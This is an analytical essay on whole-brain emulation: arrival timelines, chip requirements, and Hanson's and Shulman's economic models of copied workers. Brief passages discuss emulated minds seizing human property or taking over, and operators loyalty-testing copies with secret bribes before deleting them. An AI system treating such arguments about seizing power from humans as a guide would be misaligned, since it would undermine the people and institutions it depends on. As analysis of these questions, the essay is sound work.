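The most explicit model of when emulation might arrive is twelve years old. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 imaginary futures by drawing the uncertain quantities at random. In each future, emulation arrives when the slowest of three developments is complete:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The hardware date is the first time at which M(t) × B ≥ C, where M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys at time t, B is the project's computing budget, and C is the computing power that one emulation needs. Sandberg sampled B from a range of $1 million to $1 billion. C depended on how much detail a model must include, and he centred his guesses on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. For M(t) he fitted S-shaped curves to past data, so that progress in computing eventually levels off.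 He assumed that serious scanning research would start within the next 30 years and take about a decade. The neuroscience would start at the same time, but he gave its duration a standard deviation of 30 years.

In Sandberg's model, among the simulated futures in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% were before 2040. In a fifth of all futures, computers never became powerful enough. An older set of computing data moved the median to 2059, and a pure exponential curve, which followed the slower long-run trend, moved it to 2115. Sandberg warned that the model was in many ways just a combination of his own guesses.

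Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when emulation arrived. He thought they would start to compete with human workers at about one per million dollars. If hardware came last, as it did in 56% of futures, a million dollars bought at most one. If scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had kept improving in the meantime, which left a surplus of computing capacity. The surplus was usually less than a thousandfold, but in the most extreme quarter of futures it ran to billions. Such a surplus is called a hardware overhang, because the computing capacity already exists when the last missing piece of a technology arrives and people can use the technology at scale immediately. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extremes, which occur when brains turn out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late.

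Schons based his 2026 estimates on conversations with dozens of experts and on trends in cost and technology. He thinks researchers could build an accurate model of a fly or larval fish brain in three to eight years. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. An emulation of the particular engineer in our example would come later still, if at all.

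These dates are late compared with what many people expect of AGI. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, and writes that practically everyone who has thought about the question expects it to come before emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) comes closest to testing that claim. It reports an early 2025 survey of 67 experts about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, including brain simulations. 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Conscious emulations would be digital minds, so this implies that they too are unlikely to arrive before AGI.

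Caviola and Saad caution that the 89% may reflect confidence that AGI is near more than a belief that digital minds must come afterwards. Their sample probably also over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. The experts thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first digital mind would probably be an AI built with machine learning. In an earlier survey by Bostrom and Müller, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises, 46% of participants at AGI conferences chose emulation as one of the approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI, but none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

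### Which breakthrough comes last

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation probably depends on the order of the research. Hanson lists the same three requirements as Sandberg's model: computers, scanning and a functional model. Which of these comes last affects how much warning people get, how many emulations there are at first, and how many different people they are copies of.

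Suppose computing power is the last obstacle. Researchers can scan brains and know how to simulate them, but cannot afford to run a human emulation. They would emulate small animals for years first, giving governments plenty of warning. In the first year of human emulation, the richest projects might run one each, making a handful worldwide. These could all be copies of different people, since scanning would not be the obstacle. Their numbers would grow only as computing became cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a budget that paid for one emulation in the first year would pay for 32 ten years later.

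If scanning is the last required technology to be ready, the owner of the first good scan could run copies of it on every computer they could rent. Depending on the available chips, there might be thousands of emulations within a year, but with hardly any variety among them. Sandberg expected many emulations to be copied from a few brains. Even 16,000 of the microscopes assumed in the memo's estimate would scan only one brain a year, so the first year's emulations might all be copies of one person.

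If the functional model came last, laboratories might already have scanned many people, and a single discovery would make all the scans usable. There could be as many emulations in the first year as if scanning had come last, but they would be as varied as the people scanned. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because the initial population would be larger, though they were less sure of this than of their preference for an early arrival. A larger group drawn from many people would presumably be harder for one person or company to dominate. The disadvantage is the lack of warning, since, as Sandberg noted, the discovery could come suddenly, long after the public had concluded that the field was getting nowhere.

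It is hard to see who would build such an archive of brain scans. At current estimates each scan would cost billions of dollars, nobody could run it yet, and it might omit a molecule that later proved essential. Storage would be a smaller problem, since the finished wiring data for one brain would take up only about two petabytes. A large archive would become plausible only if scanning became very cheap long before anyone understood how to run the scans.

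In Sandberg's model, computing power was the requirement most likely to be met last, but that is probably no longer true. Renting the 20,000 chips in the memo's central estimate would cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour, which is within the range of budgets Sandberg considered. Schons says researchers lack the data to set their models' parameters correctly, and according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is not hardware or algorithms.

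The functional model may not come last, however. In the memo's timetable, researchers find the rules first, test them on a mouse, and only then scan a human. Waiting makes sense when a scan costs billions and kills any subject who is still alive. An AGI that completed the sequence in a year or two would also leave little time for anyone to build an archive. The AI-driven route would therefore probably resemble the case in which scanning comes last, with plenty of computers and very few people to copy. If Schons is right that the first emulation will be a generic blend, there might be only one template.

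### Why the last step could be abrupt

An unnamed commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggests that emulation might arrive suddenly, although most technologies improve gradually, because researchers would be copying a mind that evolution had already designed. The commenter compares this to trying to get nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. People's lock-picking tools might improve slowly for years without giving them any nanotechnology, until one more improvement let them open the door.

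Emulation is unlikely to be quite that abrupt, because animal emulations would come first. A working mouse emulation would show everyone that the method was sound. The usefulness of that warning would depend on how soon a human emulation followed. On Schons's dates, governments might have a decade or more to respond. In the memo's timetable, where a superintelligent AI directs the work, the human scan takes only two to four months once the mouse emulation has passed its tests. Governments would have to notice the mouse emulation, understand what it implied and pass laws within that time.

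### How many emulations existing chips could run

In 2014, before the AI industry had built most of its present stock of chips, Eckersley and Sandberg argued for emulation to arrive early, while processors were still slow. The memo takes its figures for that stock from AI 2027, a forecast based on chip production and trends in chip efficiency. AI 2027 projects a global stock equivalent to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

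Dividing by 20,000 chips per emulation gives the largest number of emulations that could run at once. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's cognitive work, cited in the memo, is about a thousand times lower than the amount needed to simulate its biology. The table therefore repeats the division with 20 chips per emulation.

| End of year | All chips, 20,000 each | 1% of chips, 20,000 each | All chips, 20 each | 1% of chips, 20 each |
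|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 900 | 9 | 900,000 | 9,000 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| 2027 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 million | 50,000 |

The 1% columns are more realistic because nobody would give every chip in the world to emulations, and even 1% is generous, according to the memo. At the end of 2026, that share would run about 20 emulations if each needed 20,000 chips, or 20,000 emulations if each needed 20. The larger number would be enough to replace every specialist in some professions with copies of one person.

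The lower requirement probably could not apply to an emulation in the strict sense. Twenty H100s have 1.6 terabytes of memory in total, less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. Storing even one bit per synapse would take about 270 chips. A version that ran on 20 would have to discard the wiring and use a much smaller network trained to reproduce what the full emulation does, a technique AI researchers call distillation. The result would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, but employers might still accept it.

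Distillation would also take time. The memo's author thinks a small network could probably learn to reproduce a few seconds of an emulated person's behaviour at moderate cost. It is much less clear that the network could learn how her memories and beliefs develop over months. Its trainers might have to run the full emulation through years of her life to find out. The population could therefore grow in two steps, with tens or hundreds of expensive emulations at first and, if distillation works, a much larger number of cheap imitations later.

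Even the figures for 20,000 chips may be too high. Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, but H100-equivalents usually measure computing speed. If newer chips gain speed faster than they gain memory, a stock equivalent to 40 million H100s will have less memory than 40 million actual H100s.

Spare chips would also do little to make each emulation faster. The memo puts the limit at about five times human speed, although Sandberg thought that a large overhang might allow very fast emulations. The software has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. The neuron calculations take about 11 microseconds per step, which fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times human speed but not the 10 available at ten times. At best, 2,000 emulations could do the work of about 10,000 people.

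These numbers still partly support the case for an early arrival. The projected stock of chips more than doubles each year, so a delay from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 would multiply the possible starting population by more than five. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, emulation arriving now would still have the gradual effect that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for, but if emulations needed far fewer chips from the start, it may already be too late for a gradual arrival.

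Their advice would be hard to follow in any case, because emulation would have to come before AGI to arrive early, and none of the forecasts above makes that likely. If it comes a year or more after AGI, it could run on the chips the AI industry has built by then, although AI systems will be competing for them. Price will then matter as much as the number of chips available. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation that needs 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour to run, and one that needs 20 chips costs $40.

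## How copying workers would change wages, growth and ownership

Robin Hanson assumes that the hardware to run an emulated worker costs less than a skilled person's salary, and asks what employers, lenders and the emulated workers would do next. The assumption matters because almost nobody would hire an emulated engineer at $40,000 an hour. In *The economics of brain emulations* (2009), he says he relies on standard economics because people who foresee a technology in detail mostly guess at its social effects from amateur intuition. His argument about wages uses little more than supply and demand.

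### Why pay would fall towards the cost of hardware

Suppose an emulated engineer can earn $100 an hour and the hardware to run her rents for $20 an hour. If a lender paid to copy her, the copy would start with a debt and no savings, but she could work as an engineer from the first day and would have $80 an hour left after rent. Hanson argues that the copy might find such a life worth living even while repaying the loan, so an engineer with no money could still have herself copied.

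Each copy adds to the supply of bridge-checking and lowers its price a little. Write w for hourly pay, r for hardware rent, and s for the smallest surplus she would accept on a copy's behalf, loan repayments included. She keeps agreeing to new copies as long as

w > r + s

If s is $10, copying stops when pay reaches $30. Biological engineers then earn $30 too, because no client will pay them more for the same work. A boom in bridge-building would raise their pay only briefly, because the extra demand would bring more copies into work at $30. Today a shortage of engineers can last for years while universities train more.

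Competition would then reduce s. Lenders do best with workers who need the least, so Hanson expects them to seek out capable people who value life even when it is hard. An engineer who accepts $21 would displace one who holds out for $30. Pay would end up near the subsistence wage, which for an emulated worker just covers the rent of the hardware it runs on. Hanson (2016) gives a looser figure in *The Age of Em*. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and researchers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. If hardware and utilities cost $20, pay could still be as high as about $80.

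Copies would also move into other professions, even if nobody in those professions had been willing to be scanned. A lender could pay for one copy of a scanned engineer to study accountancy, then make more copies of the trained one. Hanson thinks humans would keep jobs that need a body for longer, so cleaners would be safer than programmers. He also expects large groups of copies of the same person to do worse in creative trades, because they think alike.

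This argument holds only if sellers compete. If one company owned the only scan, it could charge $95 for the engineer's time instead of $30, still undercut every biological engineer and keep the difference. Hanson expects something like this when training is expensive, with families of copies agreeing to limit their numbers and pricing their labour as software companies price programs. If each new scan cost billions of dollars, such a monopoly could last for years. Biological engineers would lose their jobs with or without a monopoly, but under a monopoly the savings would at first go to the scan's owner instead of the people who need bridges.

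### When machines raise pay and when they lower it

Machines have been taking over jobs for two centuries while wages rose. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets out to explain both this history and a later collapse in pay with the same model. Output depends on four things:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Y is output per year and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers that help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling labour and both kinds of capital less than doubles output.

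Labour has two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do a person's job. Emulations would count towards U, and so would any sufficiently capable AI. People either consume what the economy produces or invest it:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption, P is the price of computers, and a prime marks the rate at which people add to a stock of capital.

Investors buy machine workers only when a worker's wage covers the yearly cost of owning the machine. That cost is (I + d)P, where P is the machine's price, I is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. Falling prices add to the cost because a machine loses value when newer ones are cheaper. With interest at 5% and prices falling 35% a year, a $100,000 machine has to earn $40,000 a year.

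Until wages reach that level, U is zero and each person earns αY/H. Better computers raise output, and wages rise with it, so machines complement human labour. Once machine workers are worth buying, investors keep adding them until the wage equals (I + d)P. From then on, machines substitute for human labour, and wages fall with the price of computers.

In this version every job becomes automatable at the same moment. Hanson therefore built a second version with a whole range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage people have over machines. Doing any one job better makes all the others more valuable. If machines do a fraction b of the jobs, the human wage is

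w = ρ(1 − b)Y/H

where ρ is a constant for how strongly output depends on all the jobs together. Suppose the number of people stays the same. If automation rises from 20% to 40% of jobs while output doubles, wages go up by half. If it then rises from 40% to 80% while output doubles again, wages drop by a third. Automation can therefore help workers for a long time before it hurts them, and decades of rising pay are weak evidence about what comes next.

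Machines could take over jobs quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, they go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that output per person grows by 22% a year. He also assumes that, if jobs are ranked by how large an advantage humans have over machines, the advantage three-quarters of the way up the ranking is only three times as large as the advantage a quarter of the way up.

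Hanson also illustrates the idea in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* by comparing tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The tasks people do best are on the highest ground. Machines took over car assembly in the 1920s, which lowered saddle makers' pay and raised car designers' pay. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at nearly everything, so many tasks would lie at about the same height. A small further fall in the price of hardware could then flood most of them together.

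### How output could grow while pay fell

Hanson's model also gives the steady growth rate g. While people do all the work that needs intelligence, it is

g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology and n that of the human population. Once machine workers are worth buying, it becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Population growth no longer appears in the equation, because the supply of workers no longer depends on people being born and trained. Labour's exponent α now multiplies d, because workers get cheaper as fast as computers do. The same α also makes the denominator smaller, because output can now be spent on more workers, who produce more output. The Niskanen Center calls this "closing the loop" of economic growth. At present, growth slows because each extra machine is a little less useful without extra people.

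Hanson's cautious values are α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology growing at 1% a year, population at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. From these he calculates growth rates of 4.3% before the change and 45% after it. The wage and worker rows below follow from the same equations.

| | People do the intelligent work | Machine workers are worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Doubles every 16 years | Doubles every 18 months |
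| Pay per worker | Rises by about 2.8% a year | Halves every two years |
| Number of workers | Grows by 1.5% a year | Doubles about every 10 months |

Six years after the change, output and total pay would both be about 15 times larger. But there would be about 120 times as many workers, so each would earn about an eighth of the original wage.

People could still earn good money in jobs that customers want a human to do. The Niskanen Center points out that yoga tapes did not replace yoga teachers and, if anything, seem to have increased demand for them. In Hanson's model, if such jobs retain a fifth of labour's original weight, human wages keep rising with output, which then doubles every 27 months.

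The growth figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Raising all three exponents by 20%, while slowing general technological progress to keep growth before the change about the same, cuts the doubling time after the change from 18 months to less than six. In a variant where technology improves with experience, moving less than 4% of labour's weight from people to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. Automation on that scale has surely happened many times without any such effect. Hanson set this variant aside to stay conservative. The fall in wages is more robust, because it requires only that investors can buy substitutes for workers at a falling price.

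### Whether output could double every month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month, much faster than in his formal model. Twelve doublings would multiply output by 4,096 in a year.

Hanson bases this estimate on manufacturing and on history, and the economist Bryan Caplan quotes both arguments in a critical review for Econlib (2016). Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. For the historical argument, Hanson writes in the *IEEE Spectrum* article that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers and every 900 years when they farmed, while output now doubles every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 and then 60. He concludes that another such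 change would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. More recently he has written of doubling "every few months or faster", as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. The post also questions whether two or three past transitions can tell us anything about the next one.

Caplan calls a monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He would be amazed if emulation even doubled the growth rate, so that the economy doubled every seven or eight years. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, scarce materials, suitable locations and any essential task that emulations do badly. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan seemed to accept that standard models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes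 for workers. If so, they disagree mainly about bottlenecks. Hanson's formal model cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that people can produce any kind of capital instantly and that nothing wears out.

Chip factories would probably be the first limit on growth. An advanced chip takes around three months to manufacture, and a new factory takes years to build. Twelve doublings in a year would turn the 40 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 into about 160 billion by the end of 2027, compared with 100 million in the forecast cited earlier. Emulated engineers might design factories that can be built much faster, but existing factories would have to produce the chips for the first few doublings.

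Energy would be the next limit. People now use roughly 20 terawatts. If energy use rose in step with output, a year of monthly doubling would take it to about 80,000 terawatts, or around two-thirds of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. It could rise more slowly than output, because Hanson expects emulations to run on reversible computers, which use much less energy. But the economy he describes would still mostly produce things that require materials or power. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what emulations would be producing at such a rate, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

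At a tenth of Hanson's speed, output would still double every ten months and grow 64-fold in five years. No government has had to adjust its taxes, pensions or courts to growth that fast.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Ordinary people would lose their wages in this economy, but Hanson does not think they would have to become poor. He told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that all humans would have to retire but would collectively be rich and quickly getting richer. Humans own nearly all of today's land, shares and patents, and the wealth of people who owned the right assets would grow about as fast as the economy.

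The faster the economy grows, the less a person would need in savings to live without wages, as long as she has those savings before her wages fall. If she needs $30,000 a year and her investments grow in line with output, she would need $600,000 at a 5% return, about $67,000 at the 45% in Hanson's formal model, and less than $4,000 if output doubled every month.

Many people have no such savings, and growth, however fast, will not help those who own nothing. In a passage that IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes, Hanson writes that people whose only income was their labour could die. Homeowners could also be at risk if their whole wealth was one house in the wrong place. Hanson notes that tax laws encourage people to hold their wealth this way.

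A few of the people emulated would supply most of the workforce. *The Age of Em* predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", Hanson's word for all the copies of one person. He compares the originals to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Calling them winners is odd, because the first scans would kill them and most of their copies would work long hours for little more than the rent. Hanson replies that people who agree to be copied show that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. Whether consent given before a copy exists should count is a question about the copy's moral standing.

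The people most certain to gain would be the owners of things that can't be copied cheaply, such as power stations, chip factories, land near data centres and, for a time, the best scans. Hanson expects a first-mover advantage so strong that billions of copies of the first few dozen people emulated might fill almost all jobs. He argues against delaying emulation for this reason, because computers would be cheaper by the time it arrived, which would increase the early leaders' advantage.

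### Whether owners would keep what they own

People can live on their investments only as long as courts and registries recognise their ownership. Nick Bostrom has described a future in which most people are idle investors scraping by on their savings. *Superintelligence 18*, a post in a weekly series on his book, replies that people with some capital would do quite well unless others stole it, manoeuvred it away from them, or their own numbers grew too much, and that these risks "don't seem so large". Scientific American's review of *The Age of Em*, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, argues instead that very intelligent uploads should be able to find a way to take all of our investment income, and that people would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them.

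Hanson answers by comparing humans to retirees. Workers today don't kill pensioners and take their property, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because pensioners are their relatives and friends. Emulated workers would have similar reasons to spare humans as long as they used the same banks and courts as us. He therefore advises against taxing emulated workers especially heavily, treating them as property or banishing them to a separate place.

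Caplan disputes the comparison by counting generations. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would experience a thousand years in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% in one human year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year, and 64% over two. The 0.5% is invented, and successive generations might not be independent, since a property system that survives its first decades may become harder to overturn. But Caplan is right that the emulations' society would have to stay stable for centuries of its own time to protect humans for a few months. Hanson accepts part of this in *The Age of Em*, writing that instability in the emulations' civilisation would limit the lives of slow retirees and of humans. His rough guess is that the whole era might last only a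 year or two. Caplan's argument would be much weaker if emulations ran at no more than five times human speed, the limit estimated for current chips.

Hanson also weakened his own case in the comments under Caplan's review. A reader suggested that the few people who controlled the emulations would take all the rewards. Hanson replied that control is not always easy, and asked how much "control" shareholders have over public companies today. Most people in his scenario would be shareholders like these, and would think much more slowly than the managers they were supposed to supervise.

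### Taxes, endowments and limits on copying

Hanson would rather societies simply accepted emulation and copying. If voters force politicians to act, he thinks politicians should tax emulations and copies instead of banning them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. In the engineer example, a tax of $10 an hour would raise the price at which copying stops from $30 to $40. Clients would pay more, there would be fewer copies, and the government could use the revenue to pay displaced engineers. A country acting alone would have trouble collecting the tax, because an emulation can move abroad over a data cable. Hanson also points out that if we count each copy as a person, the tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

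People could also insure themselves against losing their wages. Hanson suggests letting workers exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. A young engineer might give up a tenth of her lifetime earnings for a stake in the whole economy, which would gain value if emulation destroyed her salary. She would have to do this early, because buyers would pay little for those earnings once they expected emulation soon.

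An endowment rule would go further and allow a copy only if it came with enough wealth to live on without working. Hanson mentions such a law in the *IEEE Spectrum* article. At $20 an hour, running one emulation continuously would cost about $175,000 a year. It would need an endowment of $3.5 million at a 5% return, or about $390,000 at 45%. Copies could then turn down bad jobs, and nobody would have to work for subsistence pay, but the cost would rule out most copying. Hanson expects the profits from cheap workers to create a huge black market unless enforcement is global and draconian. He says in *The Age of Em* that limits on copying would need strong surveillance.

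A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposes treating all the copies of one person as a "citizen unit", which would receive one basic income however many members it had and would have to support any copies it made. Copies who had grown apart from the unit could leave, under a yearly quota tied to economic growth. This would remove the incentive to make copies to collect more public money, but it would do little for wages, because a unit could still profit from adding workers who earn a dollar more than their rent. Another commenter expects such hard-working units to make up most of the population. A third points out that the scheme assumes a monopoly on power that is able to enforce it.

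### Why AI might do the work for less

All of the above depends on hardware costing something like $20 an hour. Current chips would cost an estimated $40,000 an hour, which is 200 times the $200 hourly cost of a senior knowledge worker given in the 2026 memo. Even if the emulated engineer ran at five times human speed, the work a human engineer does in an hour would cost $8,000, or 40 times what the human charges.

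| Worker | Cost per hour of work | Halvings needed to reach $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 | 11 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 | 8.6 |
| Senior knowledge worker | $200 | Not applicable |
| Distilled imitation on 20 chips | $40 | 1 |
| Leading AI model on 8 to 16 chips | $16–32 | Less than 1 |

The price would have to halve about 11 times to fall from $40,000 an hour to $20. Hanson's model has it halving every two years, so this would take about 22 years. Cheaper chips alone would not be enough, because the electricity would still cost too much. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them use up to 14 megawatts, which would cost $1,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Computers would have to become at least 70 times more energy-efficient to bring that down to $20.

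AI systems would also get cheaper, and they already cost far less than emulations would. In the memo's comparison, an AI model can produce a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while the emulated engineer would need several hours and cost $100,000 or more, over a million times as much. That ratio overstates the AI's advantage if its document is worse, but the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model at the same time. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could run 200 of them.

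The gap may also last, because an emulation has to reproduce whatever the brain does, including regulating a body and the inefficiencies that evolution left in place, while AI developers can drop anything that doesn't help with the job. If AI does a task for c dollars an hour, no employer will pay an emulation more than c for it, and emulations whose hardware costs more than c an hour won't be hired for it. The wage argument would still apply, but AI would be the cheap worker and the emulated engineer would be among those displaced.

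Hanson avoided this problem by assuming in *The Age of Em* that emulation comes first, when AI is still less than halfway to human ability. In a talk about the book, he said that researchers with at least 20 years in AI typically told him their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in that time, which implies that the full distance would take two to four centuries. Calum Chace, who also writes about AI, called Hanson's confidence dogmatic. Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that expecting one event before another is no more dogmatic than expecting the reverse. The two positions were equally legitimate as forecasts, but events since then have fit Chace's much better.

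In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson wants readers to judge the book by whether its forecasts follow from standard academic theory once we grant the scenario, not by how likely the scenario is. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Hanson's standard is fair for a work of theory, but it gives little help to anyone deciding whether to prepare for emulated workers in particular. His growth equations also have no term that would distinguish emulated workers from AI.

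### What would make emulated labour matter

Emulated labour could matter economically if AI stalled well short of human ability, or if governments agreed to stop developing AI but left emulation legal. Either would restore something like Hanson's original premise, though hardware would still have to become hundreds of times cheaper before emulations could compete with ordinary professionals. Distillation could shorten the wait, because a version of the engineer that ran on 20 chips would cost only a fifth of what her biological colleagues earn. But those 20 chips could also run one or two leading AI models, so she would have to be better than those models at something clients will pay for.

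If AI development is not halted, emulations would sell only to buyers who want a particular person. At $8,000 an hour, the first viable candidates would be people who already earn about that much. A chief executive who makes $25 million for 2,500 hours of work costs $10,000 an hour, and a board might pay for a copy with the same judgement and contacts. Only a few thousand jobs in the world pay so much, so this market would be too small to set off the population explosion that Hanson describes. Emulations would also be unlikely to get many of the jobs that depend on human company, because customers who insist on a real person may not accept a software one.

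Some reviewers think the workers would soon stop resembling people. Caplan asks why employers would not copy only the most robot-like humans, the humble workaholics who never complain, so he doubts most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander goes further, and Hanson quotes him in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* as expecting emulations to be "lobotomized and drugged" until they are effectively cogs. Hanson thinks Alexander undervalues lives devoted to work, and told a reader of Caplan's review that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be cut out while leaving the rest working. His objection holds as long as brains remain hard to edit. If researchers learn to remove everything employers don't need, what remains will no longer be an emulation of anyone, and it will have to compete on price with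 AI that never had those parts.

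## How groups of identical copies could gain power

An employer could get more work from an emulated engineer, without removing anything from her brain, by running only copies of her as she was in her best hour and deleting each one after a single job. Most people would try to escape such an arrangement once they were in it, but a few might accept it. Shulman argues that groups of copies descended from those few could come to dominate first the labour market and then politics.

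### What a group gains by accepting deletion

Suppose the emulated engineer wants to go on living and works 12 hours out of every 24. Her hardware has to run for the other 12 as well, because a simulated brain still needs sleep and rest. A copy started from her best hour works for as long as she runs. The group's advantage over the individual, measured as work done per dollar of hardware, is then

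A = p(1 − f) / s

Here p is the engineer's productivity at her best relative to her average working hour, s is the share of running time the individual spends working, and f is the share of a copy's short life spent reading the brief. If p is 1.5, s is 0.5 and the briefing takes no time, the group gets three times as much work from the same chips. These values are invented, but the result fits Shulman's guess that output might rise severalfold. The advantage disappears if each copy has to spend 40 minutes of her hour reading the brief.

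For longer jobs, Shulman suggests briefing one copy, saving it, and starting more copies from that saved state. For example, an operator could save a copy that has read the drawings for a viaduct, then start forty new copies that already know the drawings, one for each span.

Copying a worker in a peak state raises output only once. Shulman expects more from training, where the gains accumulate. An operator could teach the same subject to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best performer as the starting point for the next round. If each round improved an engineer by 2%, she would be twice as productive after 35 rounds. Some training methods would work on anybody, but others would work only on her, so rivals with different workers could not use them. This depends on cheap hardware. Running 1,000 copies for a week would cost about $3.4 million at $20 an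 hour, and $6.7 billion at the $40,000 an hour estimated for current chips.

The same tools could produce workers whose loyalties the operator knows in advance. He could offer a bribe to a thousand copies of the engineer, each in a different way, observe their behaviour and their software, and then delete them. The copy he put to work would not know about the tests. Staff who pass a security check today can later change their minds. To prevent this, members of the group in Shulman's scheme agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences can change their values, and new copies start from the tested state.

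### Who would agree, and why they might win

Shulman thinks that enough people would agree to be deleted if copies of them continued. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Someone who thinks she survives might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. But the survey did not ask about that case, and it is easier to believe that one survives as a later version of oneself than as another copy running at the same time.

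Other people might see deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman's example is a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life. The operator would need only one such person who was also good at the work. He could then use the training experiments to strengthen her attitude. She might want him to, because if she cares equally about two future copies of herself, the outcome she wants is more likely if they also care equally about each other.

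Once competition had pushed pay down to the subsistence wage, emulations willing to be deleted would start to displace those that were not. In the example above, chips rent for $20 an hour and an individual engineer works half the time, so she needs $40 for each hour of work. At that price the group earns $60 for every hour that its chips run. It can therefore pay more than $20 in rent, and it bids the rent up as it adds copies. An engineer who lives on her wages can then no longer afford her hardware. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily dominate an unregulated market and make up most of the emulated population.

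A group could also profit by limiting its numbers, as Hanson expects families of copies to do. Members of a superorganism would keep to the limit because they shared the group's aims, so the firm that had paid for their training would not need a court to enforce it.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson agrees that many workers will be copies of one intensively trained person, and that they will coordinate a bit better because they share values. But in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he denies that the same process would continue until a few groups ran the world. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's.

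One reason is that shared values do not guarantee coordination. A thousand copies of the engineer may all want the same bridge finished and still order the steel twice. Hanson also notes that loyalty tends to weaken in larger groups, both in biology and in human organisations. Teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty, but nations achieve much less, and the world less still. A commenter under his post adds that it matters which values the copies share, since a million copies who all believe that the individual comes first gain nothing by agreeing on it.

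Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every copy can easily store. He doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a large mind. As copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. He also doubts that an operator could make people much more loyal without losing something else, perhaps mental agility, because evolution and culture have already spent a long time fitting human minds for loyal teams.

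A group copied from a single template would adapt poorly to varied tasks. If one copy spends a year working on bridges and another spends it on tunnels, there may be no way to merge them into one mind that has learned both. The group can keep a generalist, who will be worse than a specialist at each job, or it can keep both specialists and lose the simplicity of a single tested worker.

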